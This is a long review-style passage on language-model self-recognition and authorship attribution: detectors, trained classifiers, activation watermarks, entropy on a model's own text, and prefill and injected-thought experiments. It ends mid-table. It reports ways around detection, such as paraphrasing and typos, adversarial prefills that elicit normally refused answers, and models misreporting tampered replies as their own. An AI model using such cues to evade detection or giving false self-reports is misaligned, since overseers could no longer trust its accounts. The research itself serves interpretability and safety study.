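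Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, found the same weakness in GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote answers to exercises from a programming course, then judged whether those answers and real students' answers came from a language model. On an exercise that asked for a reflection on learning a new programming language, it labeled as model-written 63.8% of its ordinary answers, 20.6% of those it had written to sound like a student, and 6.2% of those with deliberate typos and informal language. It gave the same label to 16.8% of the real students' reflections. Its reflections were much longer than the students' in every version (3.6 times as long even with typos), so it could have done better by using length alone.

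On a one-sentence question about readable code, GPT-4o said "yes" to 66.7% of the students' answers, but to only 30.4% of its own ordinary answers and 0.4% of its answers with typos. Leinonen and Denny also asked it how likely it was that a language model had written each answer. The effect size they report for the typo condition converts to an AUC of about 0.20, so GPT-4o separated the two groups quite well but tended to rate the students' answers as more likely to be a model's.

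These two studies tested recognition of AI text in general, so they don't test self-recognition directly. They show that a model can fail to recognize its own text even as AI-written after an instruction has changed the text's style.

### Finding an edit in one's own story

*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, tested whether a model knows its own writing well enough to notice when someone else has changed part of it. The experiment used six models and 36,000 stories. One model wrote a story, the same model or another altered a passage, and the first model had to find the altered passage. Accuracy was consistently above chance but varied a lot between pairs of models. Some models' edits were much easier to find than others', and one model could be good at finding a second model's edits while the second was poor at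 finding the first's. Edits were harder to find in longer stories and when they were near the beginning or end.

Every story contains an altered passage and the model only has to locate it, so its score doesn't depend on how readily it claims authorship or how it rates famous names, as it could with a yes/no question about authorship. But a model might find the passage without knowing who wrote the rest, just by noticing a sentence that clashes with its surroundings. Zhu and colleagues could test for this by giving the same edited stories to equally capable models that had not written them. If the models that wrote the stories did better, they would be using some knowledge of their own writing.

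## Classifiers that identify which language model wrote a text

A model can fail to recognize its own writing because the text contains too little information about its author, or because the model doesn't use that information. The model's answers can't distinguish these explanations, but a separate classifier, which researchers train on texts by known authors and test on new ones, can help. If the classifier names the right author nearly every time, the texts contain enough information to identify their authors. If it fails, a better classifier might still succeed, so a classifier's accuracy gives only a minimum for how much information the texts contain.

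The ten models that Bai and colleagues tested named the right author about 10% of the time, which is chance level. Trained classifiers can exceed 99% accuracy on a similar task, though they choose from fewer candidates and learn from thousands of labeled examples. Researchers have built separate classifiers for telling machine text from human text and for identifying which model wrote a text.

### Telling machine text from human text

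The best-known early detectors needed no labeled examples. They relied on the probabilities that a language model gives to the words of a text. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a text x with slightly altered copies of it. A second model replaces short passages to make the copies, and the detector computes

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(copy).

A model tends to write text that it finds close to the most probable version, so nearly any change makes its text less probable and d is large. Changes to a human text are about as likely to raise its probability as to lower it, so d is close to zero. Making and scoring many copies is slow, and Fast-DetectGPT replaced them with a calculation at each token. When one model does all the scoring, the core of this calculation is the sum of entropy minus surprise,

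(H₁ − S₁) + … + (H_N − S_N).

Human text tends to score lower, because people more often choose words that the model finds unlikely.

Binoculars, by Hans and colleagues (2024), uses two closely related models. It divides the text's average surprisal under one model by the average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions at the same positions. The division corrects for unusual subjects. For example, a machine-written story about an odd topic might have an average surprisal of 3.0 nats and a cross-entropy of 3.5, for a ratio of 0.86. A human text on an ordinary topic might have a surprisal of 2.5 and a cross-entropy of 2.4, for a ratio of 1.04. The human text is easier to predict, but it is still classified as human because its ratio is higher.

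These detectors use a stand-in model for the unknown generator, and they work worse when the stand-in differs from the generator. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested them on texts of 90 to 220 words from five model families. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.71 on text by the oldest model in each family and 0.63 on text by later ones. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.66 to 0.58. On later models' text about new topics, Binoculars scored 0.58 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.51. The classifiers that Ko and colleagues trained on labeled texts scored at least 0.96 in every condition.

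Trained detectors have replaced the early methods, and prompted language models have since caught up with those detectors. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at judging who wrote the prose in a sample of 860 documents rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the remaining errors involve human texts that a model has rewritten or polished, where Fable scored 81%. Some of those edits changed only about 2% of the words, so whether "AI prose" is the right label is debatable.

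### Training a classifier to name the author

To build a classifier that distinguishes several models, researchers first collect texts from each. Ko and colleagues gave the same prompts to models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, so that a classifier could not identify the model from the subject of the text. They used about 150,000 texts for training.

The classifier turns each text into a list of numbers x. These can be simple counts of words, punctuation marks and short strings of characters, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the whole text. The classifier has a list of weights w for each candidate author, and it gives candidate k the probability

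P(k | x) = exp(w_k · x) / Σ_j exp(w_j · x).

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct author more probable, and in many systems it adjusts the embedding model too. Researchers then measure accuracy on a held-out test set of texts not used in training, because a classifier could score well on its training texts by memorizing them.

Four trained classifiers identified which of five model families wrote a text with at least 99.5% accuracy, where chance is 20%. The texts were held out from training but covered the kinds of subject the classifiers were trained on. One classifier uses the method from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned text-embedding models and reported 97.1% accuracy at telling apart ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. Bisztray and colleagues identified which of five models wrote a piece of computer code with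 95.4% accuracy, according to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026).

Ko and colleagues also propose a method, ATLAS, which compares possible authors directly, as in the earlier example with a text of ten a's. They adapt one language model, Qwen2.5 7B, to each model family by training it separately on that family's texts. For a new text, they compute the probability of every token under each adapted model and attribute the text to the family whose adapted model predicts it best. A few odd tokens could dominate a plain average, so they limit how much any one token counts. This limit alone raised accuracy on new model versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

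The table shows the accuracy of four methods, each of which Ko and colleagues trained on text from the oldest model in every family. For the "new topics" texts, models playing a persona wrote patents and answers in the style of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

| Method | Familiar topics and versions | New topics | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 44.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% | 31.9% |
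| Binoculars | 45.6% | 46.5% | 36.1% | 32.6% |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |

The two early detectors do better than chance here, so even a single statistic based on predictability gives some information about which model wrote a text. But the trained classifiers find far more information.

### What gives a model away

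Sun and colleagues traced much of the signal to how often each model uses particular words. Desai and colleagues describe other cues. They asked five current models to name the developer of 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 97.5% to 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The models also had to explain their answers, and the researchers collected the cues they cited much more often for one company than for the others.

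Some cues that distinguish models are in their formatting. GPT models use curly quotation marks and omit the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Other cues are in phrasing, such as GPT's hedged claims and aphorisms or Gemini's stacked adjectives and clichés. Models also differ in content. Claude's stories repeat motifs and end quietly, and Gemini's news articles contain invented sources and quotations. A model's choice of content can help identify it even when the wording is fixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, a simple classifier identified which of ten models had picked a set of ready-made story elements 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

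The cues that Desai and colleagues list come from the models' own explanations. Better evidence would come from changing one cue at a time, for example by making all quotation marks straight, and seeing whether the answers change.

### When the classifiers fail

Short texts are harder to attribute because each token gives only a little evidence. Suppose the model that wrote a text assigns each token, on average, 0.02 nats more log-probability than a rival does. The typical odds in favor of the true author are then e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, after 20 tokens and e^4, or about 55 to 1, after 200. The 90 to 220 words in Ko and colleagues' test were evidently enough. The strongest models gain little from much longer texts. In Desai and colleagues' study, Argon was 94.7% accurate on texts of 500 to 999 words by the three big companies' models and about 99% accurate on longer ones, while Opus 5.5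 stayed near 98% at every length.

Paraphrasing removes some cues, but Sun and colleagues found that the patterns identifying a model survived when another model rewrote, translated or summarized the text. They concluded that a model's habits lie partly in its content, not only in its wording. New topics reduced performance only modestly in Ko and colleagues' main test, but the size of the drop depends on the data. On OpenTuringBench, an older collection, ATLAS still scored 95.7% when the domain changed, while the best of the other trained classifiers fell from 99.9% to 62.2%.

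New model versions are a bigger problem. A classifier that learns only to separate its training examples can rely on any habit that happens to distinguish them, even one that the developer removes in the next release. Ko and colleagues argue that modeling the whole text makes ATLAS less dependent on such habits. In support of this, ATLAS trained on 1,000 texts per family identified new versions better than a standard classifier trained on all 30,000 or so (80.1% against 72.8%). However, ATLAS's accuracy still fell by about 15 points on new versions.

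Naming the exact model is harder still. Fable 5.2 named the right model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. Researchers increasingly identify only the model family. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test for AI-written code, defines a family as related models that share an architecture and training philosophy, and calls attribution to single models increasingly impractical.

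A model trained on another's output, a process called distillation, may inherit its teacher's style. Ko and colleagues tested six distilled models whose teachers were known to be GPT, Claude or Gemini models. ATLAS attributed 63.3% to 93.6% of their texts to the right teacher, depending on the model. Two of the models had different base models but the same GPT teacher, and ATLAS matched both to GPT, so it wasn't just detecting the base model.

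Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Fable had correctly named Moonshot for 77% of the texts by the previous version, Kimi K2.6. K3 came out after Fable's training data ended, so Fable might have named Claude only because it was familiar. But the three models also found Claude habits, such as dry wit, far more often in K3's texts than in those of earlier Kimi models. This fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot and other companies carried out distillation attacks on Claude, though a similar style doesn't prove that K3 learned from Claude.

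ATLAS attributed 85.2% of K2.6's texts to Claude, but in that test it could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini. Fable could usually identify the same texts as Moonshot's. These results are compatible because a text can resemble Claude's more than GPT's or Gemini's and still have distinctive features. For self-recognition, this means that distillation can make a model's writing harder to tell from its teacher's, but not impossible.

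### A signature planted in the text

Researchers can also add a deliberate signal, or watermark, which *Every Step Counts* (2025) lists as an alternative to statistics and trained classifiers. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (ICML 2026), Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder add one to a model's activations. They take a random vector, set 99.7% of its entries to zero, and add it to the activations at a middle layer for every token the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changes about 12 of the 4,096 numbers that make up the activations at each token, which slightly alters the words the model chooses.

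To test whether the mark was recoverable, they gave two copies of a model different random vectors and had both complete the same 1,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per completion. They then fed the texts back into the model and trained a small neural network to identify from the activations which vector had been used. The network classified each token, and the majority label was assigned to the whole text. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

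The researchers report over 98% accuracy, which holds for the two larger models. On news articles and answers to questions, the F1 score was 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 100% for Ministral 3 8B. It was between 88.3% and 95.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and about 84% to 85% for Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers could also identify the vector with 84.6% accuracy without training a network, by checking which of the two vectors was closer in direction to the activations. After a strong paraphrasing tool rewrote the texts, the trained network's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 89.3%.

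This is a way of marking text, not evidence that a model recognizes its own writing. The researchers chose the vector at random, and the network learned from labeled examples which vector was which. They never asked the model who wrote a text. Detection also fell to chance when a model with a different architecture generated the text, so it requires the right network as well as the right vector.

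The same paper includes the test described earlier that used no planted vector. In that test, a linear classifier used Llama 3.1 8B's activations to distinguish the model's news summaries from human ones. Its AUC was 0.99 from the summary alone, and the AUCs for the four models tested ranged from 0.986 to nearly 1.

The researchers compared this with perplexity. When the reading model also saw the article, perplexity separated the two kinds of summary almost as well, with AUCs of at least 0.97. Without the article, its AUCs were between 0.32 and 0.52, about as good as guessing for the Llama models. A model that has just read an article can predict much of the summary it would write, but it can't do this from the summary alone. The activations must therefore contain cues to authorship other than the summary's predictability.

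However, humans wrote all the comparison summaries, and the researchers didn't check whether the classifier would also accept summaries by other models. The classifier may therefore detect AI writing in general rather than the writing of one particular model.

### Comparing a model with a classifier

To find out how much of a text's information about its author a model uses, researchers would have to test the model and a classifier on the same texts with the same list of candidate authors. The model should also get some labeled examples in its prompt, since the classifier is trained on labeled examples and would otherwise have an advantage unrelated to reading ability. Other models of similar ability should judge the same texts, to show whether a model identifies its own writing better than they do.

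Barkhordar and Thapa removed many surface differences from computer programs, and a simple trained classifier could still separate GPT-5's code from other models' code with 93% to 96% accuracy. No language model that judged the same pairs scored above 58%. The code still contained information that identified its source, but these judges didn't use it. They had no labeled examples, though, and most were small or fast models, so stronger ones might do better.

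No study seems to have compared prompted models with trained classifiers at identifying which model wrote a piece of prose. Ko and colleagues tested only trained methods. Desai and colleagues compared prompted models with trained detectors, but only at telling human text from AI text. When they tested whether prompted models could identify which company's model wrote a text, they didn't include a trained classifier.

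The results allow a comparison between the model that wrote a text and other models. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic as the developer for 83.8% of its own texts. For the same texts, Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, named Anthropic 97.3% of the time, and Google's Argon did so 95.9% of the time. Argon also did worse than Opus and Fable at identifying text by Google's models. Only GPT-6.1 Sol was most accurate on its own company's texts, and it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly everything. Because the models were asked about the developer, a model could answer correctly without recognizing that it had written the text. But if writing a text gave a model special knowledge of its style, Opus should have had an advantage on its own texts. Instead, it did worse than Argon, an equally well-informed model from a rival company.

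## Lower uncertainty when a model reads its own text

A model might react to its own text without being able to say whose it is. In a May 2026 study, G. and Lindsey looked for such a reaction by measuring a model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, as it read its own text and text by other models. The model doesn't answer a question in this test, so response bias, position bias and assumptions about prestigious models can't affect the result.

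### Five models reading one another's answers

The researchers used 20 open-ended prompts, such as "What causes thunder and lightning?" and "Tell me about the French Revolution." Five instruct models answered them, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers.

This result does not follow from the definition of entropy. The imaginary reader that always gives "a" a probability of 0.6 has the same entropy whatever it reads, because its predictions never change. A real model's predictions depend on the text so far, and G. and Lindsey found that a model predicts with more confidence when that text is its own.

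Lower entropy on a model's own text would be weak evidence if only one reader were tested, because that model might write plainer text that is easier for every model to predict. Testing all 25 combinations of five readers and five writers answers this objection. If plainer text were the whole explanation, all five readers would have their lowest entropy on the same writer's answers, so only that writer would have its lowest entropy on its own text. If each reader's lowest entropy fell on a random writer, the chance that all five would have it on their own text would be 1 in 3,125.

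Suppose model A averages 0.4 nats of uncertainty on its own answers and 0.8 on model B's, while B averages 0.5 on its own and 0.6 on A's. The models' uncertainty totals 0.9 on their own answers and 1.4 on each other's. Each total includes both readers and both writers once, so if A wrote more plainly or B were more confident in general, both totals would fall equally. The difference of 0.5 nats, or 0.25 per model, therefore comes from whether the reader is also the writer.

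The design doesn't show why a model is surer on its own answers. It may treat them as its own, or post-training may have made it confident about text in that style, whoever wrote it. Answers from a model distilled from the reader would be a harder comparison, since they would be similar in style but come from a different network.

### Size and post-training

The effect grows with model size. G. and Lindsey found no effect in models with about 2 billion parameters, but at 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text than on other models' text. A drop of 0.1 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 10% fewer equally likely tokens, and a drop of 0.4 nats to choosing among about a third fewer.

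The researchers also report a much larger difference, with entropy three to four times lower on on-policy text (text the model reads under the same conditions in which it generated it) than on off-policy text, across model families and sizes. Authorship probably doesn't explain all of this, because the smallest models showed no difference in the comparison on shared prompts. Off-policy text, such as web pages, can also differ from a model's own replies in format and subject.

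Post-training produces the effect. Researchers already knew that post-training makes models less varied, but G. and Lindsey found that the drop in entropy from base model to instruct model depends on context. The drop is concentrated in the assistant's part of a conversation. It is larger when the model reads its own earlier output, and strongest when the model plays the default Assistant.

The activations of Llama 3.1 70B show a similar split. The researchers compared how the base and instruct versions represent eight quantities related to entropy and surprise. On web text, the two versions used similar directions for seven of the eight (cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74). When the instruct model read its own chat replies, the similarity to the base model was negative for all eight. The replies differed from the web text in both format and authorship, so this comparison can't separate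 the effects of the two.

G. and Lindsey tested when the effect appears by comparing versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, after successive stages of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, preference tuning then makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning finally rewards the model for its own answers. The first two stages were enough to produce some of the effect. This surprised G. and Lindsey because both stages train on text prepared in advance, not on what the model writes during training. They leave open whether reinforcement learning produces a different kind of recognition. Their results also suggest that preference tuning can spread the effect beyond the assistant's part of the conversation.

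The researchers conjecture that the effect appears early because post-training makes a model more confident about text in the assistant's format, so more of the tokens in its own replies are unsurprising to it. Unsurprising tokens would in turn make its next predictions more confident, and the effect would build on itself. The researchers tested whether unsurprising tokens make the next predictions more confident.

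### How surprise changes the next prediction

G. and Lindsey gave a model a fixed context and recorded the entropy H of its prediction for the next token, then appended one token and recorded the entropy H′ of the prediction after it. They repeated this with tokens from 20 ranks of the model's prediction, from the most likely token down to much less likely ones. Because the context stayed the same, any difference between trials came from the appended token.

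A token's surprise S means little without knowing how unsure the model was. A surprise of 2 nats is normal where many words would fit and remarkable where the model was nearly certain. The researchers therefore used the relative excess surprise, (S − H)/H, which is zero when a token is exactly as surprising as the model expected on average. The relative change in entropy was roughly linear in it:

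(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The sensitivity a determines how strongly an unexpected token raises the model's uncertainty. The intercept β is the relative change in uncertainty after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

They fitted the formula in three settings: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct about to begin its reply in 20 chats, the same model reading 50 web passages without chat formatting, and the base model reading web passages. The sensitivity was similar in all three. The intercept was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chats. The model therefore became surer in the chats even after a token of ordinary surprise.

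If H is 1 nat, a is 0.2 and the intercept β is −0.3, the entropy falls to 0.7 nats after a token with the expected surprise of 1 nat and rises to 1.1 nats after a token with a surprise of 3 nats. With an intercept of zero, the two values would be 1.0 and 1.4. The intercept can't be strongly negative at every token, since ten tokens like the first would leave about 3% of the original entropy. The chat measurements all come from the start of the reply, so they don't show how large the intercept is later on.

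The formula connects uncertainty to authorship because a model's own text is, on average, exactly as surprising as the model predicts. Another writer's text often contains tokens to which the reading model gave low probability, and these raise the model's entropy. Fast-DetectGPT uses almost the same measure of excess surprise to find machine-written text. But excess surprise isn't a reliable sign of authorship. The imaginary stranger who writes only "a" produces text that is less surprising than the model predicts, so under this formula that text would leave the model with lower entropy than its own text does.

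A correlation between surprise and later entropy doesn't show that the model uses its record of surprise, so the researchers also tried steering. They sorted the model's activations into groups by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. They moved the activations at layers 0 to 39 halfway towards one of these averages. Moving towards the high-surprise groups raised the entropy of the model's predictions, and moving towards the low-surprise groups lowered it, by roughly the amount of surprise each group represented.

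The same kind of steering along a direction that tracked entropy itself had almost no effect on the actual entropy. Steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed it by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. G. could control the model's stated claims with a direction related to entropy, but this test measured the model's uncertainty. Surprise accounts for only part of the drop in entropy, and G. and Lindsey don't know how it changes the predictions.

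### Choosing a topic before the first word

A text's subject can also make it unexpected to a model. The researchers wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with a general and a specific version, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." They sampled 50 answers to each general prompt from a base model and an instruct model. In all eight domains, the instruct model covered fewer topics and chose its most common topic more often, so its topic was largely determined before it began to write.

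They then prefilled the reply, writing its first words themselves. The prefill "Haggis is" came from the model's own answer to the specific prompt. When they placed it after the general prompt instead, the instruct model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher in every domain. The base model's entropy was lower, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down an otherwise open question.

The model had written the opening words itself, and they were the same in both conditions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the instruct model's result. The model's uncertainty depended on whether it would have written those words in that place. This effect is narrower than self-recognition in the usual sense, where a model's text counts as its own wherever it appears.

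### Reporting a prefilled reply

The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could report when someone had prefilled its reply. They told it there was a 50% chance of this, and asked it to answer the user's question, examine its own answer and end with a verdict. It could often detect short prefills. In the five domains where it did so reliably, it gave the verdict "prefilled" with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

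G. and Lindsey altered the model's stored activations to find out what the verdict depends on. As a language model reads, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer, and it uses them to take earlier text into account when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the keys and values for the general request with those for the specific one, leaving the answer untouched.

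| Request the model read | Answer | Verdict before the swap | Verdict after swapping in "Describe haggis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think of a food" | The model's own choice | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| "Think of a food" | Starts with the prefill "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The first kind of swap produced a false report in all eight domains, though the best moment to apply it varied. The second lowered the probability of "prefilled" below 0.01 in four of the five domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. Both worked even when the researchers made the swap after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it, so the model must look back at the request then and compare it with the answer.

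In one published transcript without a swap, Llama justified its verdict by describing its first sentence as "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. Tone can't be the only reason for such verdicts, because the swap reversed them without changing the answer's wording.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored numbers as the model's intention, which it compares with its reply. But those numbers also encode the request. After the swap, a model that has written about pizza is checking its answer against a request to describe haggis, and any reader could see the mismatch. This simpler check doesn't explain how the model detected the prefill before the swap, because "Haggis is" is a reasonable start to an answer about a food. The model may have registered that it would have chosen another food. It may also have noticed that the opening was abrupt, since without a prefill it could begin with a phrase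 such as "The concept I've chosen to explain is".

The researchers had expected the model's verdict to depend on surprise, as the drop in entropy does. To test this, they split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a part outside them. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reversed it, reproducing the full effect. The researchers conclude that implicit and explicit recognition use different mechanisms.

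This could explain why perplexity barely predicted Llama 3 8B's claims of authorship in Ackerman and Panickssery's study. Such claims may rely on different information than the model's uncertainty does. However, the two studies used different tasks. Reporting a prefill just after writing a reply is easier to connect with an intention than judging a text in a new conversation.

### Changing what a model seems to have intended

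An earlier experiment comes closer to changing the model's intention without changing the request. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in January, gave Claude models a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and asked what word came to mind. He prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

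Lindsey then made the prefilled word seem intended by adding a concept vector for it to the activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word. He built a vector for each of 50 words by recording the activations just before the model replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for it, but then backed away from that reason.

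He repeated the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words and measured the apology rate, the share of replies in which the model called the word an accident. Three comparisons help to interpret the result:

- Adding the vector for the prefilled word lowered the apology rate more than adding the vector for a random other word, so the match between the concept and the reply mattered.
- Adding the matching vector after the prefill, on the question about whether it was an accident, had no similar effect.
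- The model could still copy out the sentence, so the vector had not simply overwritten the text.

The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1. In a related test, Lindsey added a concept and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It did best when he added the concept about two thirds of the way through the layers, where the same intervention did not affect apologies. He concludes that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

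Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops in apologies among the nine released Claude models he tested, and many of the others showed smaller drops. The smaller drops are weak evidence because he reports each model's best result over all layers and strengths. For example, if a model's true apology rate were 80% at every setting, the lowest rate measured across 50 settings with 50 trials each would typically be about 13 points lower by chance.

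Lindsey proposes that the model checks a reply against its own earlier prediction of what it would say, though he notes that it could instead work out afresh what it would have said. The experiment better supports the first explanation, in which the model uses its earlier activations, but adding "bread" to the sentence might also change what the sentence seems to be about. "Bread" would then be a natural response, and the model could accept it without checking any earlier prediction.

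In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar objection to the test with injected thoughts. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as interventions on their activations, even after the researchers explained the difference. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not whether it came from their activations or the prompt. The researchers did not run the prefill test, but the same question arises there, since an unrelated word is unusual whether the model or someone else wrote it.

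Detecting injected thoughts, like the drop in entropy, seems to depend on post-training, though the mechanisms may differ. The base models Lindsey tested had many false alarms and did no better than chance overall, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the ability to post-training.

### Prefills in other models and longer tasks

G. and Lindsey tested models well behind the frontier, and some of their experiments used only Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts were simple, and none of the tests involved agents, whose own text alternates with files, search results and tool output. Three studies from June 2026 extend the work on explicit reports to other models and settings.

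Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten open models after prefills had led them to give answers they would normally refuse. The models still claimed 25.3% of these replies as intended, on average. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters claimed prefilled replies clearly less often than natural ones, and the largest gap was 74 points, for Qwen3 14B. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not someone had. The wording of the question matters as much here as in tests of authorship. Models that disowned a reply mostly cited their safety rules, so they may have reacted to its content without recognizing that someone else had started it.

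Another control is to ask a model about tampering in text it didn't write. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open models, using the step-by-step reasoning they write before answering. The researchers altered half of the texts, for example by deleting the second half or inserting an irrelevant step. Models performed at chance without a warning and only modestly better with one, often not significantly so. They were about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests that they noticed oddities in the argument rather than departures from what they would have written.

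Newer commercial models can do more. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers first found harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, on which a model gave the same answer to seven phrasings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for one option and asked the model whether all of its earlier words were its own. When the text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy at the highest of these rates was 67.6%. With the most helpful prompting, it detected up to 95% of such insertions.

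Opus 4.5 also often returned to its original preference without reporting an insertion. Across all the models, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Wang and colleagues found that rewriting the inserted text in another model's style made Claude models more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. This is a second case in which a model's reports about its text don't match its reactions to it, but the study measured only behavior, so it can't show whether the mechanisms match those in Llama.

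In the agent tests, each model judged whether the assistant messages in a long transcript were its own. Opus 4.5 did well on software tasks but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own when the attempt had succeeded. Models in other tests similarly claimed the better text. In one set, the testing software inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them.

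## Recognition when the model plays a character

According to the familiarity explanation, a model is more likely to claim a text as its own when the text is easier for it to predict. The low entropy that G. and Lindsey measured fits this explanation. Claims barely correlated with perplexity in Llama 3 8B, but that model was small and often did little better than chance. In June 2026, G. published a more direct test on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which recognizes its own writing much better. He also had the model play characters, from a librarian to a dragon, so that the same network could write and judge text in many voices.

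### Easy text that the model disowns

G. showed the model a short summary, asked who had written it, and recorded the probability it gave to "Me" rather than "Someone else". This probability, the claim rate, was 0.85 to 0.88 for the model's own one-sentence summaries and near zero for human text.

The familiarity explanation could account for these figures only if the human text was much harder for the model to predict. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, human text was not much harder for the smaller Llama models to predict when the article was not in the prompt.

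Llama almost never identified famous texts it has memorized, such as the Declaration of Independence, as its own, so ease of prediction cannot be the only cause. But the model has probably learned who wrote the Declaration, and this knowledge could override any cue from predictability. Memorized text without a famous author, such as the standard wording of a software license, would be a fairer test, because the model could not reject it by identifying the real author.

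The explanation could also still hold in a relative form. A memorized passage is easy for the model to predict in any role, so the model can't use that ease to identify the author. A text that is easier to predict in one role than in another would be more informative, and G. could measure this difference by using personas.

The model also said it had written summaries that came from its base model, which has different weights. It seems to recognize text it could have written, whether or not it did. A base model has had no training in an assistant's polished style, so this is also some evidence that the model doesn't look only for that style.

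### Twenty-three judges and 22 writers

G. had the model write summaries as each of 22 personas and then judge them as each of 23, with about 30 summaries for each of the 506 pairs of writer and judge. When the default Assistant was the judge, its claim rate was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. The same network wrote both, so by the usual definition of self-recognition the Assistant was wrong about the pirate's. It seems to answer "Me" for text that suits the character it is playing, not for everything the network has written.

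G. compared these claim rates with two measures of how much a persona differs from the Assistant. One is the distance between the model's average activations in the two roles. The other is an entropy gap. Let H(e, g) be the model's average entropy when it plays e and reads text that it wrote as g. The gap for a persona p is

ΔH(p) = H(Assistant, p) − H(p, p).

It is large when the Assistant is much less certain than the persona while reading the persona's text.

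The claim rate correlated with the two measures at −0.88 and −0.81, and the measures correlated with each other at +0.66. The Assistant mostly claimed text by personas that resembled it. If the relations are linear, the two measures together account for about 87% of the variation in claim rates, compared with 77% for the better one alone, so they don't measure exactly the same thing. These figures are rough because there were only 22 personas. The true correlation between the measures, for example, could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.85.

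These results support the relative version of the familiarity explanation. The Assistant's claims follow ease of prediction when it is measured relative to how easily the writer predicts the same text.

G. and Lindsey found that when five models all played a pirate, or all played a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. The drop in entropy also depended on the role, which they tested by having Llama 3.1 70B write as one of eight personas and read as the same one or another. Its entropy was lowest when the two matched, especially when both were the default Assistant. The base model showed a much weaker effect.

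### The Assistant as the point of comparison

The obvious way to extend the entropy gap to other judges is to compare each judge e with the writer g:

gap to the writer = H(e, g) − H(g, g).

For distinctive judges such as the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare, G. found that this gap did not predict which texts they claimed. A comparison with the Assistant did:

gap to the Assistant = H(e, g) − H(Assistant, g).

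This formula does not include the writer's entropy. A distinctive persona tends to identify a text as its own if it predicts the text with more certainty than the Assistant would, regardless of who wrote it.

The dragon and the pirate can show how the two formulas differ. The entropies in this table are invented, in nats per token.

| Text | Pirate's entropy | Dragon's entropy | Assistant's entropy |
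|---|---|---|---|
| Written as the pirate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
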